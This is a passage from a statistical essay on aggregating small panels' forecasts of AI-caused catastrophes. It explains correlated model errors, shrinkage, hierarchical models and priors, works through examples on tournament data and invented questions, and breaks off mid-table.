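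Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the other could replace it. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and give no confidence intervals, so the exact ranking could easily change on new questions.

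Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the overlap on a much larger scale, though with small models and on estimation problems instead of forecasts. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers would therefore count as 1.1 independent answers if they all came from one model and as 1.65 if each came from a different model.

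Using a team of thirty copies of one model instead of a single copy reduced error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74–79%. On any given question, the copies' answers varied independently around a wrong number. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

If a correlation of 0.91 also held for SaferAI's five simulated experts, they would count as 1.1 independent experts. Giving them different roles may lower the correlation. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič varied the instructions given to each copy, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of variations tested.

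AIRO prefers the most capable models, which probably makes its members' errors overlap more, and its first four members came from only two companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are individually accurate and when they come from the same developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of model family, so the evidence on shared developers is mixed. If the correlation among AIRO's members is 0.5, the four are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters, and at 0.77 they are equivalent to 1.2. Replacing one of them with a somewhat weaker model from a third company could improve the median.

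Conventional forecasting models have the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of the 28 models in a US hub for COVID-19 forecasts, estimates that averaging would have cut the error by 97% if the models had been independent and unbiased, but the actual cut was 34%. The 97% looks too high, because averaging independent, unbiased forecasts divides the average absolute error by about the square root of their number. That implies a cut of a little over 80%, which is still far more than 34%.

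### What a threshold gets right and what it ignores

Thresholds have some practical advantages. Anyone can check whether an organisation followed its rule. If it commits to a minimum of ten experts before seeing the answers, its analysts can't publish a striking 9% from one group of five and drop an unremarkable 1% from another. They could still redraw the groups until one reaches the minimum, so the organisation also has to fix the groups in advance.

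A minimum number of respondents also protects their privacy. If two people respond and the mean is public, each can work out the other's forecast by doubling the mean and subtracting their own. In a group of five, four people who share their forecasts with each other can work out the fifth. This matters for staff at AI companies, who may not want their employer to know that they expect a catastrophe. LEAP's 20 respondents from the five leading companies average four per company. The NCHS applies separate confidentiality rules before it tests precision. An AI risk panel could also set a small minimum for privacy and use another test for reliability.

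A minimum number of experts ignores how much they disagree, which also affects how reliable their average is. Suppose five experts answer 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%. Their log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard error of their average is 0.13. Thirty experts whose answers are as spread out as 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30% would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 and a standard error of 0.75. A rule requiring at least ten experts would allow only the second average to be reported, although it is almost six times less precise as an estimate of what its population of experts thinks. The NCHS avoids much of this problem by also checking the width of the confidence interval. But an interval calculated from the answers can't show whether the five agree because they all relied on the same source.

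A minimum can also make the published estimate jump when one more person answers. Suppose the XPT's analysts had required six AI experts and used the median of all experts whenever they had fewer. On the Bostrom question, they would have published 3%. If a sixth AI expert had then answered 9%, the median of the first five, the published figure would have tripled even though the new answer added little information. Shrinkage avoids this jump by giving the AI experts' own median a partial weight that rises with each additional answer.

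## How does shrinkage borrow information from related questions?

Shrinkage moves a group's average forecast part of the way toward a steadier value, the *target*. Suppose two experts average 40% on one AI question, while larger groups of similar experts averaged between 1% and 15% on a dozen related questions. The 40% could be right, but two unusually worried people could easily have produced it, and the related results suggest that a bigger group would have given a lower figure. Shrinkage lowers the forecast using a formula that gives the related questions a lot of weight when two people have answered and little when thirty have. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength", a phrase of John Tukey's.

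### Where the idea came from

Bayes' rule combines data with a *prior distribution*, which describes how common different true values are before seeing the data. Usually nobody knows the prior. Robbins showed in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) that a statistician who faces many similar problems can often learn what they need to know about the prior from the data. One of his examples concerns counts. Suppose that last year 800 drivers had no accidents and 160 had exactly one. If each driver's accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the best estimate of the accident rate for a driver who had none is 160/800, or 0.2 a year. This calculation requires no assumption about how rates vary among drivers. Robbins called this approach *empirical Bayes*.

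The other origin of shrinkage is a theorem in Stein (1956), *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*. The theorem is about estimating several averages at once from independent, normally distributed data. With three or more averages, some rule has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each average from its own data alone, whatever the true values are. In 1961, James and Stein published a simple rule of this kind, which shrinks every estimate toward a common point.

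Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explained the James–Stein rule as a form of empirical Bayes and used it to predict the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season from each player's first 45 attempts. Shrinking the early averages toward their common mean cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds. One player's results can improve the forecast for another, even though they play independently, because the 18 early averages together show how much players typically differ, and therefore how much of an unusually high or low early average is probably luck.

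In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot adapted the rule to estimate income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents, where the census sample was too small to be reliable. The US Census Bureau adopted their method. Later methods based on it are part of *small-area estimation*, the branch of survey statistics that estimates quantities for places or groups with few respondents. A US government programme still uses the Fay–Herriot model to estimate poverty in each county, according to *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021). An AI risk panel has much the same problem, because only a few experts answer each question, just as the census sampled only a few residents of each small town.

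### The two-level normal model

Suppose n experts answer a question, and let y be the average of their forecasts in log-odds. (Converted back to a probability, this is the geometric mean of odds.) Let θ be the average that a very large number of similar experts would have given. The analyst sees y but wants θ. The model has two levels:

- Chance in who answers: y varies around θ with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the within-question variance, the variance of individual forecasts on one question.
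- Real differences between questions: θ varies from question to question around the target μ with variance τ², the between-question variance.

Both distributions are normal. θ describes the group's opinion, not the event, so it includes any mistake that nearly all such experts share, and shrinkage can't remove that mistake.

Now take a weighted average of the group's own result and the target, (1−w)y + wμ, and look for the best weight w. The error of this estimate is

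(1−w)(y−θ) + w(μ−θ).

The two terms are independent and each has mean zero, so the expected squared error is

(1−w)²·σ²/n + w²·τ².

A larger w reduces the noise from having few experts but adds error from treating the question as typical. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, which statisticians usually write as B:

B = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + τ²)

Some books instead use B for the weight on the group's own average. The derivation uses only the variances, so it doesn't require normal distributions. If both levels are normal, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate, and the posterior variance of θ is τ²B.

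Multiplying the top and bottom of B by n/τ² gives B = (σ²/τ²)/(n + σ²/τ²). Shrinkage therefore has the same effect as adding σ²/τ² imaginary experts who all answer μ.

If σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, experts' forecasts on one question have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and the odds of the true group answers typically differ from the target by a factor of about 2.7. Shrinkage then has the same effect as adding four imaginary experts who all forecast the target. The weight on the target, B, is therefore 4/6 = 0.67 with two real experts, 4/9 = 0.44 with five and 4/34 = 0.12 with thirty.

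People disagree far more on some AI questions than in this example. If the XPT's non-zero forecasts of extinction caused by AI were normally distributed in log-odds, the range of their middle 90% would imply a σ² of about 16. With τ² still at 1, B for five experts would be 0.76.

### Six questions worked through

Suppose a panel forecasts six events that AI might cause by 2035, and different numbers of experts answer each question. The shrinkage target is the weighted average of the six group results in log-odds. The weights are proportional to 1/(σ²/n + τ²), so results from larger groups count for more. The target is −2.73, or 6.1%.

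| Event caused by AI | Experts | Group average | Log-odds | B | Shrunk log-odds | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National blackout | 2 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.67 | −1.96 | 12.4% |
| Large bank failure | 3 | 1% | −4.60 | 0.57 | −3.53 | 2.8% |
| Annulled election | 5 | 9% | −2.31 | 0.44 | −2.50 | 7.6% |
| Model copying itself out of control | 8 | 4% | −3.18 | 0.33 | −3.03 | 4.6% |
| Cyberattack costing $100 billion | 12 | 15% | −1.73 | 0.25 | −1.98 | 12.1% |
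| Accident killing 1,000 people | 30 | 3% | −3.48 | 0.12 | −3.39 | 3.3% |

*Invented answers, with σ² = 4 and τ² = 1.*

For the blackout, the calculation is 0.33 × (−0.41) + 0.67 × (−2.73) = −1.96, which converts to 12.4%. The estimate for the accident hardly moves, because thirty people answered.

Shrinkage can also change the ranking. The blackout looked much more likely than the cyberattack before shrinkage, and afterwards they are almost level. Efron and Morris also found that the ranking changed when they analysed rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. B ranged from 0.10 in the cities with the most precise data to 0.88 in the city with the least precise data. That city had the highest raw rate, relative to what its residents' ages would predict, and dropped to twelfth after shrinkage. When every group has the same number of respondents, B is the same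 for all of them and the order can't change.

Shrinkage also makes the estimates more precise. The 95% interval for the true group answer on the blackout runs from 4% to 91% using the two experts alone, and from 3% to 41% after shrinkage. But this assumes that the analyst knows μ, σ² and τ² exactly, which never happens in practice.

### A threshold is a crude form of shrinkage

A sample threshold is also a choice of B. If enough people answered, the analyst reports the group's own average, so B = 0. If too few answered, the analyst substitutes a broader figure, so B = 1. The XPT's analysts did this when they merged AI experts with other experts. Suppressing the figure has much the same effect as setting B = 1, because readers then have to rely on what they know about similar questions.

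The formula for expected squared error gives σ²/n when w = 0 and τ² when w = 1. The group's own average is therefore the better of the two when σ²/n is below τ², which means when n is above σ²/τ². This is the best possible threshold, and its expected squared error is whichever of σ²/n and τ² is smaller. Putting w = B into the same formula gives the error of shrinkage:

(σ²/n)·τ² / (σ²/n + τ²)

Dividing the threshold's error by this gives

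1 + (the smaller of σ²/n and τ²) / (the larger of the two).

The ratio is always above 1, so shrinkage always beats the best threshold. The ratio reaches its maximum of 2 when σ²/n equals τ², or n = σ²/τ², so the threshold does worst relative to shrinkage at the sample size where the analyst has to decide whether to publish.

| Experts | Group's own average | Target only | Best threshold | Shrinkage |
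|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

*Expected squared error in log-odds when σ² = 4 and τ² = 1. The best threshold is four experts.*

Most thresholds in use do worse than the table's, because organisations choose them without considering σ²/τ². With a minimum of thirty experts, a question that 29 people answered would get the target as its estimate. The expected squared error would be 1, about eight times that of shrinkage. Thirty is the best minimum only if σ² is thirty times τ². With σ² = 4, true group answers would then typically differ from the target by a factor of only 1.4 in odds. Group answers to questions about AI vary much more than that, unless the questions are nearly identical.

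Shrinkage also avoids the sudden jump that a minimum of six experts would have caused on the XPT's Bostrom question. If we treat the medians, 9% for the five AI experts and 3% for all experts, as averages in log-odds, shrink toward the 3%, and keep σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, the estimate is 5.6%. A sixth AI expert who also answers 9% raises it only to 5.8%.

### Estimating the variances

The six-question example took σ² and τ² as given. An empirical Bayes analysis estimates them from the forecasts themselves, along with μ.

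To estimate σ², the analyst adds up the squared distance of each forecast from its question's average, over all questions, and divides by the number of forecasts minus the number of questions. The six questions have 60 forecasts, so the divisor is 54. Separate variance estimates for each question would be very unreliable for the smallest groups. If σ² is really 4, the variance calculated from two experts' answers is below 0.07 one time in ten and above 10 one time in ten. If two experts happened to agree, their average would seem very precise, and the analyst would barely shrink it.

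Pooling the variance can make estimates less accurate if experts really disagree more on some questions than on others. Said (2017), in *Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 25 groups with different numbers of observations. A single pooled variance gave more accurate results than separate variances when the groups had the same true variance, but not when the true variances differed a lot. In an AI risk panel, each question often has very few forecasts, which favours pooling. Another option is to shrink the variances as well.

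For τ², the starting point is that group averages differ for two reasons, real differences between questions and noise from small groups. If every question has the same number of experts, the variance of the observed averages is about τ² + σ²/n, so subtracting σ²/n leaves an estimate of τ². The James–Stein rule gets B from the same information. For m questions that the analyst shrinks toward their own mean, it is

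B = (m−3)·(σ²/n) / S,

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the m averages from their mean. If the averages lie far apart compared with the noise, S is large and there is little shrinkage.

If the averages lie unusually close together, the formula can give a B above 1, which would push each estimate past the target. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, work through data on heart surgery in ten New York hospitals. Each hospital has a quality index with a standard error of 1, and the statewide average is 0. Their target is fixed at 0, so the multiplier is m−2 = 8. S is 11.62 and B is 8/11.62 = 0.69, which reduces the best hospital's index from 2.05 to 0.64. If S had been 6, B would have been 1.33 and the best hospital's estimate would have been −0.68, worse than average. The *positive-part* James–Stein rule prevents this by setting any B above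 1 to 1, and it always has a lower expected total error than the original rule.

Shrinkage toward the questions' own mean requires at least four questions because of the m−3 in the formula. If the model holds, S is τ² + σ²/n times a chi-square variable with m−1 degrees of freedom, since calculating the mean uses one of the m degrees of freedom. The average value of 1/S is then 1/((m−3)(τ² + σ²/n)), so multiplying by m−3 makes the estimate of B right on average. With three questions the multiplier is zero, so no shrinkage occurs. If the analyst fixes the target beforehand, three questions are enough, because estimating the target no longer uses a degree of freedom.

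Four questions are a bare minimum, and the improvement at that point is small. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, give an exact formula for the expected error when all groups are the same size. Relative to leaving the averages alone, the error with m questions and an estimated mean and B is 1 − B(m−3)/m. Where B is 0.5, the point at which shrinkage halves the error if μ, σ² and τ² are known, the results are:

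| Related questions | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to no shrinkage | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

So the factor of two over the best threshold is an upper limit. Estimating the target and strength of shrinkage from six questions loses half of the possible gain, though the positive-part rule recovers a little of that half.

When groups have different sizes, each has its own B. An analyst can find τ² by solving the equation that Fay and Herriot used:

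Σ (yᵢ − μ)² / (σ²/nᵢ + τ²) = m − 1

Each squared distance on the left should, on average, be about as large as the variance it is divided by, so each ratio should be about 1. The right side is m−1 instead of m because the analyst also estimates μ, recalculating it for each trial value of τ². If the left side is below m−1 even when τ² = 0, the averages differ no more than chance would explain, and the analyst sets τ² to zero.

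For the six invented questions, the left-hand side is 12.4 at τ² = 0 and falls to 5 at τ² = 0.90. This estimate of τ² is close to the assumed value of 1, but it is very uncertain. If the model is right, the left-hand side at the true τ² lies between 0.83 and 12.83 in 95% of cases, so any τ² from 0 to about 11 is consistent with the data. The blackout estimate would be 5% at the lower end of that range, the same as for every other question, and 32% at the upper end. Six questions are therefore too few to determine how much to shrink, and the answer depends largely on the analyst's prior beliefs, which are explicit in a hierarchical model.

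### Using predictors to set the target

Fay and Herriot fitted a regression that predicted a small town's income from tax returns, housing data and the average income of its county. They then shrank the estimate from the town's own sample toward this prediction instead of toward one national average. A poor town in a rich county therefore had a different target from a poor town in a poor county.

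In the formulas, the prediction for question i replaces μ, and τ² becomes the variance of the true answers around the predictions. Better predictors make τ² smaller, and shrinkage then helps more. For an AI question, a predictor could be the year by which the event must happen or the superforecasters' answer to the same question. Suppose experts have averaged 1.5 above superforecasters in log-odds on other questions, and the superforecasters put an event at 1%. The experts' predicted average is then −4.60 + 1.5 = −3.10, or 4.3%. If five experts average 9% and using the predictor cuts τ² from 1 to 0.5, B rises from 0.44 to 0.62 and the estimate is 5.8%.

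Each predictor uses another degree of freedom. For groups of the same size, the multiplier m−3 becomes m−4 with one predictor and m−5 with two, so the minimum number of questions rises to five and then six. An analyst with eight questions who tries several predictors and keeps the best will probably find one that fits by luck. The estimated τ² will then be too small, and the estimates will move too far toward the target. Deciding which questions or groups should supply the target is a large part of building a model for a real panel.

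### Questions that really are unusual

Stein's theorem is about the total error over all questions, so shrinkage can still increase the error on a single question. If θ is the true group answer, the expected squared error of a shrunk estimate on that question is (1−B)²σ²/n + B²(θ−μ)². This is smaller than σ²/n, the error of the group's own average, only if θ is within √(σ²/n + 2τ²) of the target μ. With five experts and the values in the example, that limit is 1.67 in log-odds. For a target of 6.1%, shrinkage reduces the expected error if the true group answer is between about 1.2% and 26%, and increases it otherwise. If the true answers follow a normal curve, about 9% of questions fall outside that range.

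*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, shows the effect in a simulation of ten true values, nine between −0.8 and 1.9 and the tenth equal to 4. Shrinkage toward 0 reduced the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1 and improved the estimates of the first nine, but it nearly doubled the error on the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. In the baseball data, Roberto Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 attempts, and shrinkage cut his forecast to .290. He was known from earlier seasons as an exceptional hitter, and he averaged .346 for the rest of the year.

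As a remedy, Efron and Morris proposed *limited translation*, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves one by more than a fixed number of standard errors. With a limit of 0.68, Clemente's forecast became .351. In theory, this limit cuts the largest possible error on any one player from 4.6 times that of the raw average to 1.5 times, while keeping 80% of the overall reduction in error from shrinkage. But it made the forecast worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then averaged .316. His forecast was .218 with the limit and .244 with full shrinkage. In the AI example, the same limit would leave the blackout at 20% instead of 12%.

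Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2025) argue in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* that decisions about individual cases need a different kind of weight. Ordinary shrinkage treats all the other cases as equally relevant, which leads to what they call the "tyranny of the majority". Their method still shrinks toward a common mean, but it sets each person's or firm's weight from its own past record. It suits quantities measured repeatedly, such as a worker's earnings, but an AI question that a panel answers once has no past record to use.

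The choice of loss function also matters, because a sum of squared errors counts errors on every question equally. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would accept a larger error for one hospital if the errors for others fell by more. Similarly, few people would accept a worse estimate of extinction risk in return for better estimates of chatbot sales from the same panel. The statistical protection is to pool only questions whose true answers could plausibly come from one distribution. Even then, among questions with the same number of forecasts, the one with the highest raw average gets the largest downward correction. This correction is right on average but a serious mistake if the risk really is exceptional.

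### Intervals that are too narrow

The variance τ²B describes the remaining uncertainty only if the analyst knows τ² and μ. The simplest empirical Bayes interval uses estimates of both as if they were exact. Datta and Ghosh point out that this understates the true error, and that the problem is worst when the estimate of τ² is zero or much too small.

An estimated τ² of zero is quite likely when there are few questions. Suppose four experts answer each of six questions, with σ² = 4 and τ² = 1. The subtraction method then gives an estimated τ² of zero or less about 22% of the time. When it does, the analyst would give all six questions the same estimate, and the formula τ²B would put the uncertainty around it at zero. With twenty questions, the estimated τ² is zero or less about 4% of the time.

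Treating B = 0.69 as exact gives every hospital in the data a standard error of 0.56. Morris and Lysy instead average over the plausible values of τ², using a prior that gives all positive values equal weight. This reduces B to 0.57 and gives standard errors of about 0.66 for hospitals near the average, 0.79 for the best and 0.81 for the worst. The best and worst hospitals have the largest standard errors because a mistake in B changes their estimates the most.

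Adding questions reduces the problem faster with some methods than with others. *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (Sen, Hirose and Lahiri, 2025) reviews intervals for the Fay–Herriot model. For the simple kind, the gap between the stated 95% and the true coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of areas, so it can still be large when an analyst pools only a few areas. Newer intervals correct the largest part of the gap, and the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/m^1.5.

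The 95% intervals that Morris and Lysy recommend contain the true value at least 94.5% of the time for 4, 10 and 20 groups of equal size, whatever the size of τ². When τ² is close to zero, they contain it more often than that, so they are wider than necessary if the questions hardly differ.

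## How is a hierarchical model of a small AI risk panel built?

A *hierarchical model* gives the shrinkage target and variances their own probability distributions instead of treating their estimates as exact. It estimates everything together, so uncertainty about how much to shrink widens the final intervals. It can also distinguish a high average that occurs because everyone thinks the event is likely from one that occurs because the question happened to reach people who give high answers to everything.

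### The parts of a forecast

Let yᵢⱼ be the log-odds that forecaster i gives on question j. The basic model is a sum:

yᵢⱼ = μ + qⱼ + gₖ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- μ is the average over all questions and forecasters.
- qⱼ, the question effect, is how far answers to question j usually lie above or below that average. Its variance is τ².
- gₖ, the group effect, is how far the forecaster's group, such as AI experts, usually answers above or below the other groups.
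- aᵢ, the forecaster effect, is how far this person usually answers above or below their own group. Its variance is ω².
- eᵢⱼ, the residual, is whatever remains, such as this person's particular view of this question. Its variance is s².

If μ is −3, the question effect 0.5, the group effect 0.8, the forecaster effect −0.6 and the residual 0.2, the forecast is −2.1 in log-odds, or 10.9%. Statisticians call the question and forecaster effects *crossed* because each person answers several questions and each question has several respondents. The within-question variance σ² in the formula for B equals ω² + s², where ω² is the variance from forecaster effects, which stay the same across a person's answers, and s² is the residual variance. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) uses a related log-odds model, with groups of experts, for sparse forecasts that change over time.

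The model has one group effect for all questions, which is a strong assumption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters in the XPT were furthest apart on AI risk and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. In log-odds, the two gaps are nearly equal, at least for extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3% for extinction from AI and superforecasters gave 0.38%, a gap of 2.1 in log-odds. Nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war and superforecasters gave 0.074%, a gap of 2.0. A single group effect of about 2 would fit both questions.

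A model that gives each group the same log-odds shift on every question would not fit the XPT's Bostrom question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hadshar gives medians of 9%, 46% and 87% for AI experts by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for superforecasters. The gap in log-odds narrows from 2.3 to 1.2 to 0.8. A better model therefore adds a term for each combination of group and question, so that a group can differ from its usual position on a particular question. The larger the variance of this term, the less one group's answer helps predict another's.

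### Why it matters who answered each question

In the XPT, people who gave higher risks for AI also gave higher risks, on average, for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. So an average depends partly on who answered.

Suppose Ana's forecasts are usually 1.5 higher than the typical forecaster's in log-odds, Ben's are about the same and Carl's are 1.5 lower. Ana and Ben answer question X, while Ben and Carl answer question Y. If the typical forecaster thinks X and Y are equally likely, the average forecast for X is still 1.5 higher than for Y, a factor of 4.5 in odds. Ben gave the same forecast for both, so the model can attribute the difference to the people. If nobody had answered both, and Ana and Carl had answered nothing else, the model could not separate the effect of the people from the effect of the questions.

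The same correction could apply to the five AI experts whose median for AGI by 2030 was 9%. Suppose all thirty AI experts had answered ten other questions, and on these the five averaged 1.0 higher in log-odds than the thirty. If ω² and s² are both 2, the model attributes 10 × 2/(10 × 2 + 2) = 91% of that difference to lasting forecaster effects. Subtracting 0.91 from the log-odds of 9% gives 3.8%, an estimate of what all thirty would have said. Estimating the forecaster effects also reduces the variance of the five experts' average from 0.8 to 0.44, and with τ² = 1, B falls from 0.44 to 0.30.

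This correction can't account for people who skip a question because of their view on it. If AI experts who found the AGI question silly skipped it but answered everything else normally, the correction couldn't detect this from their other answers. Dropout raises a similar concern. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader puts dropout at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the remaining experts might share a bias, which would become part of the group effect.

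### Dates and nested events

Five people who each give a probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 supply fifteen numbers, but far fewer than fifteen independent pieces of evidence. Someone who expects AGI soon will give high answers for all three dates. A model that treats the dates as unrelated questions will be overconfident, and it may also estimate a lower probability by 2050 than by 2030.

Splitting the forecast into steps avoids the second problem. For each person, the analyst calculates the probability by 2030, then the probability by 2050 if the event has not happened by 2030, and so on. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for two successive dates, the step between them is (p₂ − p₁)/(1 − p₁). For illustration, the medians give steps of 9%, 41% and 76% for the AI experts and 1%, 20% and 68% for the superforecasters. The model works on the log-odds of each step, then multiplies together the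 chances of the event not happening in each step, so the cumulative probabilities cannot fall over time. Allowing each person's effects to be correlated across the three steps deals with the overconfidence.

Extinction and catastrophe need a similar link. Suppose thirty experts average 2% for a catastrophe and three of them average 1% for extinction. If the analyst shrinks both toward 6.1% with the σ² = 4 and τ² = 1 used earlier, the catastrophe estimate becomes 2.3% and the extinction estimate 2.9%, but extinction cannot be more likely than catastrophe. The analyst can avoid this by modeling the probability of a catastrophe and then the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in extinction.

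This split also shows that most of the disagreement about extinction between the XPT's groups was about whether a catastrophe would happen at all. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which was 25% for AI experts (3% out of 12%) and 18% for superforecasters (0.38% out of 2.13%). In log-odds, the groups were only about 0.4 apart on this chance but 1.8 apart on catastrophe itself. A model would use each person's own pair of answers instead of a ratio of medians.

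### Choosing the target

Choosing the target means deciding which questions or groups are similar enough to inform each other. The statistical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that nothing known before seeing the answers distinguishes the questions, so one common distribution can describe them. A practical test is whether one could predict, before seeing any forecasts, which of two questions will get the higher answer. A catastrophe by 2100 should get a higher probability than one by 2030, so those two questions are not exchangeable.

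Questions that fail the test can often become exchangeable once the model includes what distinguishes them. For example, after the model accounts for the deadline and the number of deaths, the remaining differences between two catastrophe questions may be unpredictable. Experts can become exchangeable in the same way. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, covers the case in which an analyst knows too little to distinguish between experts. In the model, every expert then has the same accuracy and calibration, every pair of experts has the same correlation, and the best weights are equal.

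When one group's forecast of a question is noisy, shrinking it toward another group's forecast of the same question may work better than shrinking it toward the average of different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does something similar with repeated forecasts by an AI system, shrinking their average toward a centre specific to each question, such as a human crowd's forecast where one is available. The analyst then has to choose which crowd to use, and a handful of answers is too little data to settle that choice.

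### The XPT's forecast of AGI by 2030

The five AI experts' 9% for AGI by 2030 has two obvious targets, the 3% median of all 12 to 15 experts and the 1% median of the 27 to 32 superforecasters. With the assumed B of 0.44, the calculations are:

- Toward 3%: 0.56 × (−2.31) + 0.44 × (−3.48) = −2.83, or 5.6%.
- Toward 1%: 0.56 × (−2.31) + 0.44 × (−4.60) = −3.32, or 3.5%.

The variances used to calculate B are assumed, because Hadshar reports medians and not individual answers. The XPT's extinction forecasts are more spread out than assumed here and imply a B of 0.76, which would make the two estimates 3.9% and 1.7%. The calculation also uses medians in place of average log-odds, and with five people these could be quite different.

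Another problem is that the five AI experts are among the 12 to 15 experts, so the 3% already includes the answers it is supposed to correct. If we treat the medians as averages, the remaining experts must have averaged between 1.3% and 1.7%, close to the superforecasters' 1%. Shrinking the 9% toward 1.5%, the middle of that range, gives 4.1%.

| Target | Value of the target | Estimate for AI experts |
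|---|---|---|
| All experts, including the five | 3% | 5.6% |
| The other experts only | about 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters, adjusted for the usual gap | 6.7% | 7.9% |

*Estimates for AGI by 2030, starting from 9% with B = 0.44.*

The last row uses the group effect. On catastrophe and extinction from AI by 2100, AI experts' forecasts were 1.8 and 2.1 higher than superforecasters' in log-odds. Adding the average of these gaps to the superforecasters' 1% predicts 6.7% for AI experts. Their actual 9% is close to that, so the model hardly changes their forecast. But two questions about catastrophe are weak evidence for the gap on a question about AGI.

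Some other results support using all experts as the target. On the Bostrom question, the AI experts' medians for 2050 and 2100 were within two percentage points of those of all experts. On another question, about when an advanced AI system would arrive, the nine AI experts and the 23 or 24 experts of all kinds both gave a median of 2046, while superforecasters gave 2060. This suggests that the AI experts did not expect much faster progress than other experts, and that their 9% for 2030 may be partly due to chance. The overlap between the groups also weakens this evidence, because it makes some agreement automatic.

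### When a large group disagrees with a small one

Shrinking five AI experts' forecasts toward those of thirty superforecasters is controversial because the two groups disagree systematically, not just by chance. The main argument for it is that a forecast should use all the relevant evidence. The two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so there is no good reason to ignore either. The groups' disagreement also reflects recruitment, not only knowledge. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

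However, shrinking toward 1% is hard to justify if the goal is to estimate what AI experts think. With the assumed variances, it makes the estimate worse if the true group answer is above 5.1%. If AI experts are about 2 log-odds units above superforecasters on AI questions, as they were on catastrophe and extinction, their true answer would be around 7%, and shrinking the estimate to 3.5% would make it less accurate.

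The formula moves one group 44% of the way to the other because it assumes that the groups' true answers are usually within a factor of about 2.7 of each other in odds, not because the groups reached a consensus. That assumption is probably wrong for these two groups, since the disagreement that Karger and colleagues reported also survived months of discussion. If the variance between their answers is really 4 instead of 1, B falls to 0.17 and the estimate is 6.3%.

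A sensible compromise is to estimate each group's opinion first, allowing for the usual gap between the groups, and then combine these estimates to forecast the event. The weights should depend on each group's likely accuracy and on how much the groups' errors overlap. The number of respondents should matter only because it affects how precisely we know each group's opinion. Thirty superforecasters shouldn't get six times the weight of five AI experts if most of each group's error is shared by all its members. Weighting the groups' log-odds equally gives 3.1% for AGI by 2030 with the original medians.

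### A prior for the variation between questions

The parameter τ is the standard deviation of the true answers around the target. With only five or six related questions, its estimate is often exactly zero. Maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable, also often gives zero.

Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, propose a small penalty that keeps the estimate of τ above zero. The penalty has the same effect as a weak prior whose density is proportional to τ. When the ordinary estimate would be zero, the penalised estimate is about one standard error above zero. The effect of the penalty disappears as the number of groups grows. For the six invented questions used earlier, the penalty raises the estimate of τ from 0.82 to about 1.14.

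A full hierarchical model averages over all plausible values of τ, so it needs a prior for τ. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends starting with a uniform prior, which treats all positive values as equally plausible. He tested it on data from eight schools on the effects of coaching for a US university entrance exam, where it worked well and implied that τ was probably below 20 points. With only the first three schools, the same prior allowed implausibly large values of τ, and the schools' estimates moved too little toward the mean. For fewer than about five groups, Gelman therefore recommends a *half-Cauchy* prior, which is fairly flat up to a chosen scale and then falls gradually. For the three schools he set the scale at 25 points, a little higher than he expected τ to be.

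He warns against the once-popular inverse-gamma prior on τ² with both parameters set to a tiny number such as 0.001. This prior looks neutral but favours values of τ near zero, which the data can never rule out, so the results depend on which tiny number the analyst chose.

The national blackout, which two invented experts put at 40%, shows how much the choice of prior matters.

| Prior on τ | Estimate for the blackout |
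|---|---|
| Uniform | 14% |
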